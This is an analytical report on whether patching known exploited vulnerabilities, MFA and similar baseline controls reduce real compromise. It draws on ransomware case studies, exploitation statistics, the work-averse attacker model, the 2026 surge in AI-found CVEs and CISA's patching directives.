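# Does closing the most exploited attack routes reduce real compromise?

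## How intrusions happen and what counts as evidence

A compromise occurs when an attacker gains unauthorised control of an account, a device or a network. Attackers have thousands of ways to do that, but security agencies in several countries believe that a few account for most of the damage: software flaws that have long had a fix, stolen passwords, and some commonly used techniques for spreading through a network from the inside. The agencies therefore publish lists of flaws that attackers already use, such as the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in the United States. They also publish short lists of baseline controls, the basic protections they want every organisation to have, such as Australia's Essential Eight and the UK's Cyber Essentials. They advise organisations to fix those flaws and adopt those controls before turning to rarer dangers.

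It is hard to establish whether organisations that follow this advice suffer fewer compromises, mostly because nobody counts compromises reliably. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice. The Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, a think-tank report on cybersecurity statistics, describes the SolarWinds case, in which attackers planted malicious code in a widely used program's updates in March 2020 and defenders discovered it only in December. Victims who do notice have reasons to keep quiet. The Atlantic Council examined nearly two hundred incident reports by US listed companies, of which seven included a cost. Estimates of worldwide losses for 2022 range from about $5 billion to $8.4 trillion.

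Nearly all the available data also come from attacks by people. A far more capable AI attacker might find another way in where people gave up, so a benefit against human attackers may not carry over to AI attackers.

An attack route is a way into or through a system. Many routes start from a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can use. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw, and a patch is the software maker's fix. A publicly disclosed vulnerability usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software maker has released a fix, so prompt patching cannot help. For other flaws, the exposure window matters, which is the time a system stays open to attack because its owner has not applied the fix.

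Some attack routes don't require a flaw. A stolen credential, typically a username and password, lets an attacker log in as a legitimate user. The standard defence is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app or a physical key.

### One ransomware intrusion in four steps

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. In August 2022 it hit Advanced, a British company that supplies software to the National Health Service. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the company £3.08 million, and the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives an unusually exact timeline of the attack.

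The attacker gained initial access, the first entry into a victim's systems, at 20:50 on 2 August by logging in to a customer product called Staffplan through a remote-access service with a valid username and password. How they obtained these is unknown. The product had no MFA. Advanced had tested a working MFA system in the spring of 2021 but had not extended it to every customer, partly because it planned to replace the older products and partly because it expected customers to object. The ICO judged that MFA would likely have kept the attacker out and so prevented the rest of the attack.

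An ordinary login gives access to only part of a network, so the attacker next needed more privileges. At 02:21, five and a half hours after the first login, they gained the rights of a domain administrator, an account with control over a whole group of machines. Investigators concluded that the attacker had likely used a vulnerability known as Zerologon, or CVE-2020-1472. They could not confirm this because Advanced kept no accurate log of what it had patched, and rebuilding the servers afterwards erased the traces of the attack. Microsoft had released a patch for Zerologon almost two years earlier, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned within weeks that attackers were using the flaw. The patch would have blocked this route, though a patient attacker might have looked for another.

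The attacker began moving between machines less than three minutes later, using the administrator account to reach numerous parts of the network and switching off antivirus software along the way. Restricting administrator rights would limit this spread, because an attacker who captures an account that manages only one group of machines gains only that group. Capita, a British outsourcing company, lacked this separation when ransomware struck it in March 2023. According to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025), staff or testers had flagged the weakness at least three times. The law firm Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements* (2025) reports the regulator's view that tiered administrator accounts would likely have prevented the spread.

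At Advanced, the attacker copied about 19 gigabytes of data and, 29 hours after the first login, started the ransomware, which reached roughly 395 machines. About 658 customer organisations lost access to their software for between 18 and 284 days. Patches and MFA are no use once the ransomware is running, but backups can shorten the outage if the attacker cannot reach them, so government warnings recommend them alongside the other controls. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2025), a joint advisory led by the US cyber defence agency on a ransomware group called Akira, lists three immediate actions: fix known exploited vulnerabilities, enforce MFA that resists phishing, and keep offline backups. The key actions in the FBI's *#StopRansomware* (2026), on a group called Gunra, also include patching exploited flaws in internet-facing systems and keeping separate backups, as summarised in *CISA, FBI, Release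 Advisory on Gunra Ransomware*. In one case, Gunra's members had deleted the backups at both a victim's main data centre and its recovery site.

The Advanced case also shows why such cases are hard to count. The company had MFA on the two products that handled about 95% of the personal data in its health network. The attacker came in through the part that handled the remaining 5% and reached the whole network. Advanced's Cyber Essentials Plus certificate covered its corporate network but not its health network. A survey that asked companies whether they used MFA or were certified could therefore have recorded Advanced as a protected company that was compromised anyway. A regulator's files cover only victims, so they can't be used to work out how many companies with the same gaps went the year without a compromise.

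### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for closing the most exploited routes combines three claims: attacks concentrate on few routes, an organisation that closes those routes suffers fewer compromises, and, most ambitiously, total compromise falls too because attackers do not simply switch to other victims. Each claim could be true while the next is false, as can be seen in an example with invented figures.

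Suppose attackers compromise 100 companies in an industry each year, and the compromises are concentrated, with 60 happening through the same three routes. Every company in the industry then closes those routes. Of the 60 attackers who would have used them, 20 find another way into the same company and 40 give up on it. The industry now has 60 compromises a year, a drop of 40% rather than the 60% one might have expected from those routes' share of compromises. Of the 40 attackers who gave up, 30 compromise companies in other industries instead, so compromises across the economy fall by only 10.

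Security researchers call this switching "displacement", and attackers may switch to another route into the same victim or to another victim. Incident records can show fairly well how concentrated intrusions are. Measuring how closing a route affects an organisation requires comparing organisations, and measuring the effect on total compromises requires data on everyone, including those who did nothing. The Atlantic Council illustrates the difficulty with police operations against ransomware gangs. Governments stepped these up, yet Microsoft's figures appeared to show attacks nearly tripling in 2024. The available data cannot show whether attacks would have quadrupled without the operations, or whether the gangs bought new tools and moved to weaker targets.

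Displacement might also depend on how many organisations adopt a control. If plenty of accounts without MFA remain, attackers can target those instead and lose little, so total compromises might start to fall only once adoption passes some threshold. The Atlantic Council raises this possibility but does not estimate the threshold.

### Ranking the evidence

*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) takes up an older criticism that the field has enough techniques but is too unclear about what would count as evidence. Evidence for a control's effect on compromise can be roughly ordered from weakest to strongest.

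Proxy measures, such as the number of patches an organisation has applied or the share of staff with MFA, rank lowest as evidence. They are easy to collect, but they measure effort, which can increase without improving security. For example, US government guidance once recommended complicated passwords and frequent changes. An auditor could have seen compliance rise every year while users rotated between similar passwords and added "123!" to the end, and attackers learned these patterns.

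Simulated attacks provide better evidence because they test defences against specific threats. Such and colleagues tested the controls in the Cyber Essentials scheme on four fictional firms. They drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random and found that 137 affected at least one firm, and that the controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) explains that this does not mean 98.5% protection, because the exercise assumed timely patching, which is often missing in practice, and real attackers do not pick flaws at random. A cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks and defences, improves on this by letting an attacker choose and adapt, but it still cannot show how often anyone would attack the real network.

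The next kind of evidence compares real organisations with and without a control. Woods and Seymour collected 18 studies that linked organisations' security measures to real outcomes, eleven from industry and seven from universities, and such comparisons were the most common design. Their value depends on the outcome measured. An insurance claim implies a loss, while an infected laptop may mean very little if the security team cleans it the same day. Industry has the best data, but vendors sometimes evaluate their own products and are unlikely to publish a study in which their product fails. Researchers also tend to study what they can see from outside, such as open network ports, so a control inside the network may look unproven only because few people have examined it.

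Before-and-after studies follow the same organisation through a change, so its size, industry and culture stay roughly the same. But organisations often adopt a security control after a bad year, and an average year would probably have followed anyway. Attackers also change their habits in the meantime. Including a comparison group that made no change over the same period removes much of the resulting bias.

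Randomised trials are the strongest design, because chance alone decides who gets the security control. None of the 18 studies was randomised, though randomised security experiments exist on other questions. In UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, an eight-month trial with 19,500 hospital employees, training did little to stop staff from falling for simulated phishing emails. Researchers at the UBC Sauder School of Business randomised more than 1,200 organisations in Asia to test whether firms improve their defences after learning their own security level. Firms became more likely to fix computers that were sending spam but did not act on phishing sites hosted on their servers. This experiment came closer to measuring real compromise, but it tested the effect of information, not of a technical control.

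Even a perfectly run trial of MFA would not establish how much it reduces the total number of compromises. If attackers who fail against the protected group turn to the unprotected one, compromises there rise, and the comparison overstates MFA's benefit to the economy as a whole.

A single study settles little, whatever its design. Le adapts a grading system from medicine that applies to a body of work. Under it, evidence is strong when several independent studies agree and their methods can be checked, and limited when it comes from one study or from a population unlike the one in question.

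### Relative risk, odds ratio and confounding

Comparisons usually end in a ratio. The figures below are invented. They cover 2,000 organisations over one year, half of them with MFA.

| | Compromised, with MFA | Compromised, without MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run IT department | 16 of 800 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Badly run IT department | 24 of 200 (12%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |
| All organisations | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

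In the bottom row, the risk of compromise is 4% with MFA and 10% without. The relative risk is 4% divided by 10%, or 0.4, so organisations with MFA had 60% less risk. The odds ratio compares odds instead, meaning the number of organisations that were compromised divided by the number that weren't. The odds are 40 to 960 with MFA and 100 to 900 without, which gives an odds ratio of 0.375. The two measures nearly agree when compromise is rare. Some studies invert the relative risk, which here would mean reporting that organisations without MFA were 2.5 times as likely to be compromised.

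In this invented example, MFA has no effect. In the upper rows, well-run organisations have a 2% risk with or without it, and badly run ones have a 12% risk either way. MFA appears to work in the bottom row only because well-run organisations adopt it more often and are also safer for other reasons. This is confounding, in which a third factor leads to both the control and the good outcome, making the control look effective.

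The same pattern appears in real data. Woods and Seymour cite a study of ransomware victims in which 69% of organisations with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA does not help restore encrypted files, so the more likely explanation is that careful organisations had both MFA and a better recovery plan.

Confounding can also hide a real benefit. Banks invest heavily in security and still face many attacks, because criminals want what they have. Many organisations buy protection only after an incident, so the well-protected ones include many past victims. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's review of research on cyber risk, shows how simple statistics can then link more security spending, or more updates, to more compromise. The benefit reappears when the analysis accounts for how exposed and how attractive each organisation is.

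The clearest worked case comes from Israel, where the state statistics bureau surveyed firms in 2020 and 2021 about twenty security precautions. In the raw figures, firms that took more precautions had more incidents. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, corrects for this with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts how many precautions a firm takes but should have no other connection to its incidents. The instrument was whether the firm had fully implemented government guidance from 2017, well before the period in which the survey counted incidents. Of the 993 firms that knew of the guidance, 384 had done so. After this correction and an adjustment for traits that attract attackers, more precautions were linked to fewer incidents. For the riskiest firms, large ones with online sales and cloud services, adopting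 six basic precautions cut the estimated probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. That is a relative risk of 0.53 but an odds ratio of 0.18, which makes the reduction look much larger because incidents are common among these firms.

The correction depends on a questionable assumption, because managers who fully carry out more than 140 pages of guidance are probably careful in ways that twenty yes-or-no questions miss, and some of the benefit may come from that care. The outcome is also broader than compromise, because the survey asked whether a firm had to handle an attack, which includes failed attempts. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled one reported any harm.

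## How few flaws and techniques account for most intrusions

The claim that attackers concentrate on a few routes rests on records of attacks, most of which belong to companies that sell security products. These companies count different things.

### The share of vulnerabilities that attackers use

CISA has estimated that attackers have used under 4% of all published vulnerabilities. Its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog has 1,477 entries, according to *The KEV Paradox* by Empirical Security, a company that sells data on exploitation. That is about 0.4% of the 400,837 public vulnerabilities that Heaton (2026) analysed in *Counting vulnerabilities tells you almost nothing about risk*. The catalog is short because CISA wants credible evidence of real attacks before it lists a flaw.

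Looser definitions of exploitation give higher shares. Jacobs and colleagues pooled attack records from several security companies and arrived at roughly 5%. Empirical Security counts every flaw for which it has observed exploitation activity, which comes to more than 17,000, or about 6% of published vulnerabilities. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites research that puts the exploited share at about 15%, and lower for recent flaws.

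A count based on observed activity can overstate how many flaws lead to intrusions, because it can include a flaw even when the attack failed against a patched server. It also gives a flaw used once the same weight as one used a million times, which hides how concentrated attacks are. Allodi reports that, for most types of software, the top 10% of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of the attacks on a million internet users.

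Exploited flaws also cluster in certain products. Heaton found 15,006 recorded vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and evidence that attackers had exploited 33 of them, or 0.2%. FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls, had only 284 recorded vulnerabilities, but attackers had exploited 24, or about 8%. The gap is partly due to researchers examining the kernel constantly and reporting every fault. Many kernel flaws are also useful only to an attacker who already has access to the system, whereas anyone on the internet can try to attack a firewall at the edge of a network. The average exploitation rate across all published vulnerabilities is therefore a poor guide to the risk of any one product.

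A small set of flaws can affect almost every organisation. In 2022 data from 9.6 million machines, cited by Empirical Security, KEV flaws made up 2.4% of all vulnerabilities ever found, but 98.3% of organisations had had at least one.

### How intrusions begin

Attackers also get in by routes other than software flaws. The most cited count of entry routes is the annual Data Breach Investigations Report from Verizon, the US telecoms company, which combines its own cases with data from incident responders, police and industry. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches and 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Another 13% began with stolen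 credentials, so the two routes together accounted for 44% of breaches. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that flaws outranked stolen credentials.

That ranking depends on counting only the first step. Credential abuse's share rises from 13% to 39% when Verizon counts it anywhere in the attack. Attackers often get in through a flaw and then use passwords they find inside to go further. The reverse also happens. At Advanced, the attacker logged in with a valid password and then probably used the Zerologon flaw to gain administrator rights. A count of first steps would record that case as credential abuse and omit the flaw. Verizon's figures are therefore not a good reason to patch first and leave login security for later.

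The rise from 20% to 31% is also hard to interpret, because shares must add up to 100%. Exploited flaws can gain share because attackers use them more or because logins have become harder to steal. Verizon's researchers attribute the change mainly to organisations falling behind on patches rather than to attackers using AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. The data predate the latest AI models.

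Verizon's collection is not a random sample of breaches either. Cisco Talos, the threat research unit of the network equipment maker Cisco, also investigates break-ins for clients, and the shares in its smaller set of cases can change a lot between quarters. Cybersecurity Dive reports that exploitation of internet-facing services began 62% of its cases in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly 40% in the fourth. Ransomware fell from almost half of all cases in the first half of the year to 13% in the last quarter, so the mix of attackers was changing as well. Phishing, in which attackers trick people into opening a file or giving up a password, came second in the fourth quarter. In both sources, exploited flaws are the most common route and a handful of routes begin most intrusions, but neither source gives a share that is reliable to within a few percentage points.

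### Why attackers keep using old exploits

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) argues that an attacker with a working exploit does best to ignore other flaws until that exploit stops earning enough. Turning a vulnerability into a reliable exploit takes skill and time, with no guarantee of a profit. Reusing a finished exploit takes almost no work, because automated tools can disguise it within minutes so that antivirus software no longer recognises it. Much security advice assumes instead that an attacker will eventually use any flaw available.

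The model describes mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary machines and often get their tools from the same underground markets. It leaves out specialised groups that study one victim and tailor the attack. A mass attacker puts off building a new exploit when

C / r ≥ 1 + M × δ / (λ + δ)

Here C is the cost of building the new exploit and r is the revenue from one compromised machine, so C/r is the number of machines the attacker must compromise to recover that cost. M is the number of machines the new exploit would reach but the old one would not. The patching rate λ measures how fast owners protect their machines, and the discount rate δ measures how much the attacker prefers money now to money later. The fraction at the end is less than one, so each additional machine counts as only part of a machine.

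As an invented example, suppose an exploit costs $50,000 to build and each compromised machine earns $5, so the attacker needs 10,000 machines to break even. With a discount rate of 0.1 a year and a patching rate of 0.9, at which about 60% of machines get the fix within a year, the fraction is 0.1. If the new flaw affects the same software version that the attacker already exploits, it reaches no additional machines, so M is zero and building the exploit is pointless. If it reaches 50,000 additional machines, they count as 5,000 and the attacker still waits. If it reaches 200,000, they count as 20,000 and the attacker builds the exploit at once.

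The model implies that mass attackers will use one exploit for each software version and ignore that version's other flaws. Allodi and colleagues therefore suggest that a filter blocking the one popular exploit may be better value than updating the software, since an update can break things and most of the flaws it fixes would never have attracted a mass attack. The filter would suit a factory that cannot update its control systems, but it would give poor protection against a targeted attacker or anyone who can easily build a second exploit.

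The model leaves unclear whether faster patching would push attackers on to new flaws sooner. According to the paper's text, patching reduces the income from an old exploit until a new one becomes worth its cost. In the formula, though, a higher patching rate makes the right-hand side smaller, which favours waiting, because owners will soon patch against the new exploit too.

To test the model, Allodi and colleagues used the antivirus company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers over up to three years. Symantec's software identifies attacks by their signatures, patterns that the researchers matched to CVEs. They left out 112 of the 1,573 signatures because these pointed to more than one flaw. They then looked at pairs of successive attacks on similar machines, about 2.3 million observations. If attackers avoid work, the second attack should usually use the same flaw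 as the first. It should less often use a flaw in a different version of the same program, and almost never a different flaw in the same version.

Pairs of attacks on the same flaw were the most common in every category of software. The rest of the predicted order held for browser plug-ins. The data contained no second flaws for office-type programs, and the two rarer kinds of pair were too close to separate for servers. Internet Explorer was the exception, with more attacks on a second flaw in the same version than on flaws in other versions. The researchers traced this to a single pair of flaws disclosed 98 days apart. The exploit code for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so the second exploit took almost no work to develop. Attackers used both, as the model predicts when C is close to zero.

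Attackers also kept using old exploits for years. A machine became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than a repeat of the old one only after about 800 days, and about 20% of attacks 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the life of an exploit at two years.

The fit is suggestive but loose. The model explains roughly 10% of the variation in how many machines an attack reaches, and the data, collected in 2013, do not identify who launched each attack. The same pattern could also arise because few people can write good exploits, or because attackers struggle to find good suppliers for the other parts of an operation. Allodi and colleagues doubt the first explanation, because underground markets have many competing sellers, but they cannot rule out the second.

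More recent evidence contradicts the model's prediction that attackers wait more than 100 days before replacing an old exploit with a new one. React2Shell was the most targeted vulnerability of 2025 in Cisco Talos's annual ranking, although researchers discovered it only in December. ToolShell, which dates from June, came third. Attackers now start exploiting some new flaws within days, perhaps because exploits have become easier to build, but they still concentrate on the same few flaws.

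The model also bears on AI, which could make exploits cheaper to build. Allodi and colleagues note that the all-powerful attacker of traditional security theory is a special case of their model, in which building an exploit costs nothing. If the exploit in the invented example cost $5 instead of $50,000, the attacker would have no reason to delay building it, even if the flaw reached no additional machines. It would then no longer follow from the model that attackers concentrate on a few flaws. Whether AI makes exploits that cheap is an empirical question, and there is some early evidence from 2026.

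### The surge of 2026

In April 2026, AI models that are very good at finding software flaws began searching decades of old code, and the number of published CVEs rose sharply. If attackers used whatever flaws existed, exploitation should have risen sharply too. Talos has tracked both counts for several years, and *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) compares them at the end of September with a year earlier.

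| Period | New CVEs | Change | Additions to KEV | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29,166 | | 187 | |
| 2024 | 40,289 | +38% | 186 | −1% |
| 2025 | 48,196 | +20% | 241 | +30% |
| January to September 2026 | over 70,000 | +105% | | +37% |

Counts of CVEs and KEV additions have never moved closely together. In 2024, CVEs grew by more than a third, while the KEV catalog grew no faster than before. In 2025, KEV additions grew faster than CVEs, by 30% compared with 20%. In 2026, CVE growth jumped to 105%, while growth in KEV additions rose only to 37%. CVEs passed 100,000 for the year by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Cisco Talos's *Enough Ripples, And You Change The Tide*, and those for 2025 from the company's review of that year.

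Microsoft's monthly security releases show the same gap. They averaged about 100 advisories a month before June. Talos's post *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) counts 975 in September, three of which attackers were known to have exploited. Veracode's *CISO Risk Intel Brief* counts 974, with two exploited. October brought 1,415 advisories, with one exploited (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

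Talos's explanation resembles the work-averse model in that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they reuse the same ones against many organisations. A thousand more Windows flaws add little for an attacker who can already break into unpatched Windows machines. Part of the gap has a simpler explanation, though. Defenders used AI tools to find many of these flaws, and vendors published them together with a fix, so attackers had no head start.

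Google's figures are less reassuring. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company's threat researchers counted an average of 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 and 18 a month from January to August 2026, a rise of about 70%. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month. The rest, which attackers began exploiting after a fix was out, nearly tripled from about 2.5 a month to 7.

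Part of the disagreement with Talos comes from what each list includes. Google's count covers flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, 141 in eight months of 2026 against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The KEV catalog also includes old flaws that CISA has only recently confirmed as exploited, which made up 39% of additions in 2025 and 33% in 2026. If the 39% share held throughout 2025, additions of newly published flaws rose by roughly half, which is much closer to Google's figure. Even a 70% rise is less than the doubling in CVEs, so the share of new flaws that attackers exploit probably fell, although the number clearly did not.

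Greig also gives an example of how quickly attackers now respond. In February an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust, a remote-access product, and the flaw became public. Within four days Google saw one group of attackers using it, and within a week five more. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program before and after a patch, to learn what the patch fixed, than to search for unknown flaws. Each published fix would then reduce the effort of building the next exploit, and the work-averse model depends on that effort. This makes it more important that organisations install fixes quickly.

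The comparison is also provisional, because CISA lists a flaw only after it has evidence of attacks, and some of the flaws published in the autumn may join the catalog later. Dontje expects the surge in CVEs to subside once AI has worked through the old code and developers use it to check new code before release, but the number of exploited flaws may not follow the same pattern. Talos also has a commercial interest, since the same post recommends one of Cisco's own products to cover the period before a patch.

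Hinton points out that the KEV catalog counts distinct flaws, not attacks or breaches. This puts a more basic limit on what the 2026 data can show about compromise. If attackers used the same 200 flaws against twice as many victims, compromises would double but the catalog would not change.

### What the records miss

The figures above cover only what defenders noticed, and defenders' lists can differ widely. VulnCheck (2025), a company that keeps its own catalog of exploited flaws, added 54 flaws in September 2025 after evidence of attacks on them first became public. By 2 October, 42 of these (78%) had not yet appeared in CISA's list. VulnCheck also found evidence of attacks on another 47 older flaws while reviewing past records. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its count of zero-days may not include all exploitation and may change as past incidents come to light.

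This bias barely weakens the claim that attackers use a small minority of flaws. If Empirical Security, which has the widest detection, had missed as many exploited flaws as it found, the true number would be 34,000, still under 9% of the 400,837 public vulnerabilities in Heaton's data. For attackers to be using even a quarter of those vulnerabilities, the number would have to be about 100,000, six times as many as Empirical Security has detected.

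The finding that attacks are concentrated among a few of those flaws is less certain, because detection favours common attacks. A signature-based sensor like Symantec's can recognise an attack only after someone has noticed a similar one and written a signature. Allodi describes an analysis of 20 zero-days in which two accounted for millions of attacks and most of the others for only a few dozen. An exploit that hits a few dozen machines worldwide could easily miss every computer with a sensor, or reach one whose sensor has no signature for it. Rarely exploited flaws will therefore be missing from the lists far more often than widely exploited ones, and attacks will look more concentrated than they were.

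Each flaw missing from these lists involves few machines, so the great majority of compromises would probably still come from popular routes if every attack were visible. But harm is not spread evenly across compromises. A spy who breaks into one ministry with an unknown flaw appears in these counts, if at all, as one attack among millions. The lists therefore describe the danger well for a small business worried about ransomware, but a defence contractor or a telecoms company has more reason to distrust them.

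Verizon's chart of how intrusions began, reproduced in Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), also covers only known routes. Intrusions with no known route may differ from the rest, because a criminal who logs in with a valid password can look like an employee, and an intruder can delete logs. Flaws used after entry are even harder to count. For example, the use of Zerologon at Advanced is unconfirmed.

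## Lists of known exploited vulnerabilities and the race to patch

An organisation that cannot fix every flaw can start with the ones attackers already use, if someone keeps a reliable list of them. CISA has kept one since November 2021, when it ordered US government agencies to fix every flaw in its new Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog by a set date. The catalog can reduce compromises only if system owners patch listed flaws sooner than they otherwise would, and before attackers reach their systems. There is good data on how fast owners patch but much worse data on when attacks begin.

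### How a flaw enters the catalog

US federal civilian agencies must follow CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the binding operational directive that created the catalog. The directive does not apply to national security systems or private companies, though anyone can use the catalog. CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update.

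*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study for the security ratings company Bitsight, reports that CISA counts an attempted attack as exploitation whether or not it succeeds, but does not count scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing demonstration code. Most of the evidence comes from security companies, researchers and other governments, and CISA meets the people who report an attack to go through what they saw. Its analysts also search public sources every day. They accept a vendor's word that attackers are using a flaw in its own product, but trace news stories and other companies' announcements back to the original source. If they still have doubts, they make an internal note and wait for better evidence.

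CISA removes an entry from its catalog only if the vendor's update does more harm than the flaw, and restores it once the vendor fixes the update. An entry therefore means that attackers have used the flaw at some point, though they may no longer be using it. By 5 December 2026 the catalog had 1,814 entries, according to an unofficial tracker, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

CISA lists a flaw only once it has a remedy, so a zero-day stays off the list while owners are most exposed. Edwards also suspects that CISA passes over flaws in software that federal agencies rarely use. This may partly explain why VulnCheck's catalog of exploited flaws runs ahead of CISA's.

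Before 2021, agencies mostly ranked flaws by their score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. CISA objected that many of the highest-scoring flaws are so complex that nobody has seen an attacker use them. Attackers also combine lower-scoring flaws, using one to get into a system and others to gain more privileges, so a team that patches in order of score can leave every flaw in such an attack unpatched.

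BOD 22-01 gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could set shorter deadlines, and Edwards found that from the spring of 2022 it mostly set three weeks. CISA granted no waivers. An agency that could not patch a system in time had to take it off the network or isolate it. Agencies also had to report their progress, but missing a deadline carried no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

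### The 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced that order with BOD 26-04, which also replaced a 2019 directive on severe flaws in internet-facing systems. One stated reason was that AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" between the release of a patch and the first attacks (CISA, 2026). The other, according to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026), was that agencies can no longer keep up with the number of published flaws by patching everything at the same pace.

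An agency now checks four things about each flaw on each machine: whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attack gives partial or total control of the machine. CISA publishes the last three for every CVE, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide by Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners. The agency has to work out for itself which of its machines outsiders can reach.

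The table below rearranges the directive's deadlines as copied in InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*. Deadlines are in calendar days, and "check" means the agency must also look for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, outsiders cannot reach it | next upgrade | next upgrade | 60 | 60 |
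| Not in KEV, outsiders can reach it | 60 | 14 | 14 | 3 |
| In KEV, outsiders cannot reach it | 14 | 14 | 14 | 3 + check |
| In KEV, outsiders can reach it | 14 | 3 + check | 3 | 3 + check |

An agency never has more than 14 days to fix a listed flaw. Adding a flaw to the catalog shortens its deadline unless the deadline was already three days, in which case listing adds the check. An agency can gain time by taking a machine off the internet. For a listed flaw that gives attackers total control but that they cannot exploit automatically, this extends the deadline from three days to 14.

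CISA added the check because patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. The accompanying guidance, summarised by the legal blog Inside Privacy, tells agencies to save the contents of a machine's memory and other fragile evidence before they patch, all within 24 hours of the listing, and to finish a report within 72 hours. After it was attacked in 2022, Advanced rebuilt its servers without first saving such evidence, which erased the traces of the attack.

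Agencies had until 7 August 2026 to update their policies, and the new deadlines become binding on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP brought its own new rules for cloud companies forward by about six months to match. These companies must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise.

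CISA was already setting very short deadlines in the autumn. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that agencies had until that Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Of the seven deadlines on 0dayNews's list that had not yet passed in early December, three gave agencies three days and four gave them 14. Nobody can yet know how often agencies will meet such deadlines once all of them apply.

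The short deadlines are feasible only because CISA lets agencies postpone most of the work. Tenable reports that when CISA tried the method on one large civilian agency's flaws, 1% fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for the affected system's next major upgrade. This trade-off is sensible if attackers concentrate on few flaws, as the records suggest.

Postponing some patches carries a risk that CISA warned about in 2021, that attackers will combine flaws. The postponed group includes flaws that give total control of a machine, as long as outsiders cannot reach the machine, attackers cannot automate the attack and nobody has yet seen it used. An intruder already inside the network could use such a flaw as the next step. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust makes a related criticism in SecurityWeek, arguing that the method rates the damage a flaw does to the machine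 it sits on but ignores whether an attacker could use that machine to gain administrator rights elsewhere.

Others doubt that agencies can carry out the directive. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws without a patch. In Mascellino's report, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked who, after deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff, would make sure that agencies assess their risks properly rather than just tick boxes.

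### Does listing speed up patching?

Edwards's study for Bitsight is the most detailed on how the catalog affects patching. The company scans the whole internet from outside and can recognise many flaws without attacking anything. Edwards used its 2023 scans of 1.4 million organisations, which covered 7,772 flaws. Of these, 195 were in the KEV catalog, about a fifth of the catalog at the time. For each organisation he recorded when the scans first and last found a flaw.

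Many flaws were still open when the study ended, so averaging the repair times would have left out the slowest cases. Edwards instead used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. Applied to flaws, it estimates the time by which half have been fixed, accounting for those still open.

Organisations took 174 days to fix half of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, compared with 621 days for other flaws, about 3.5 times as long. They still fixed only 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline, with each flaw weighted by how often it turned up.

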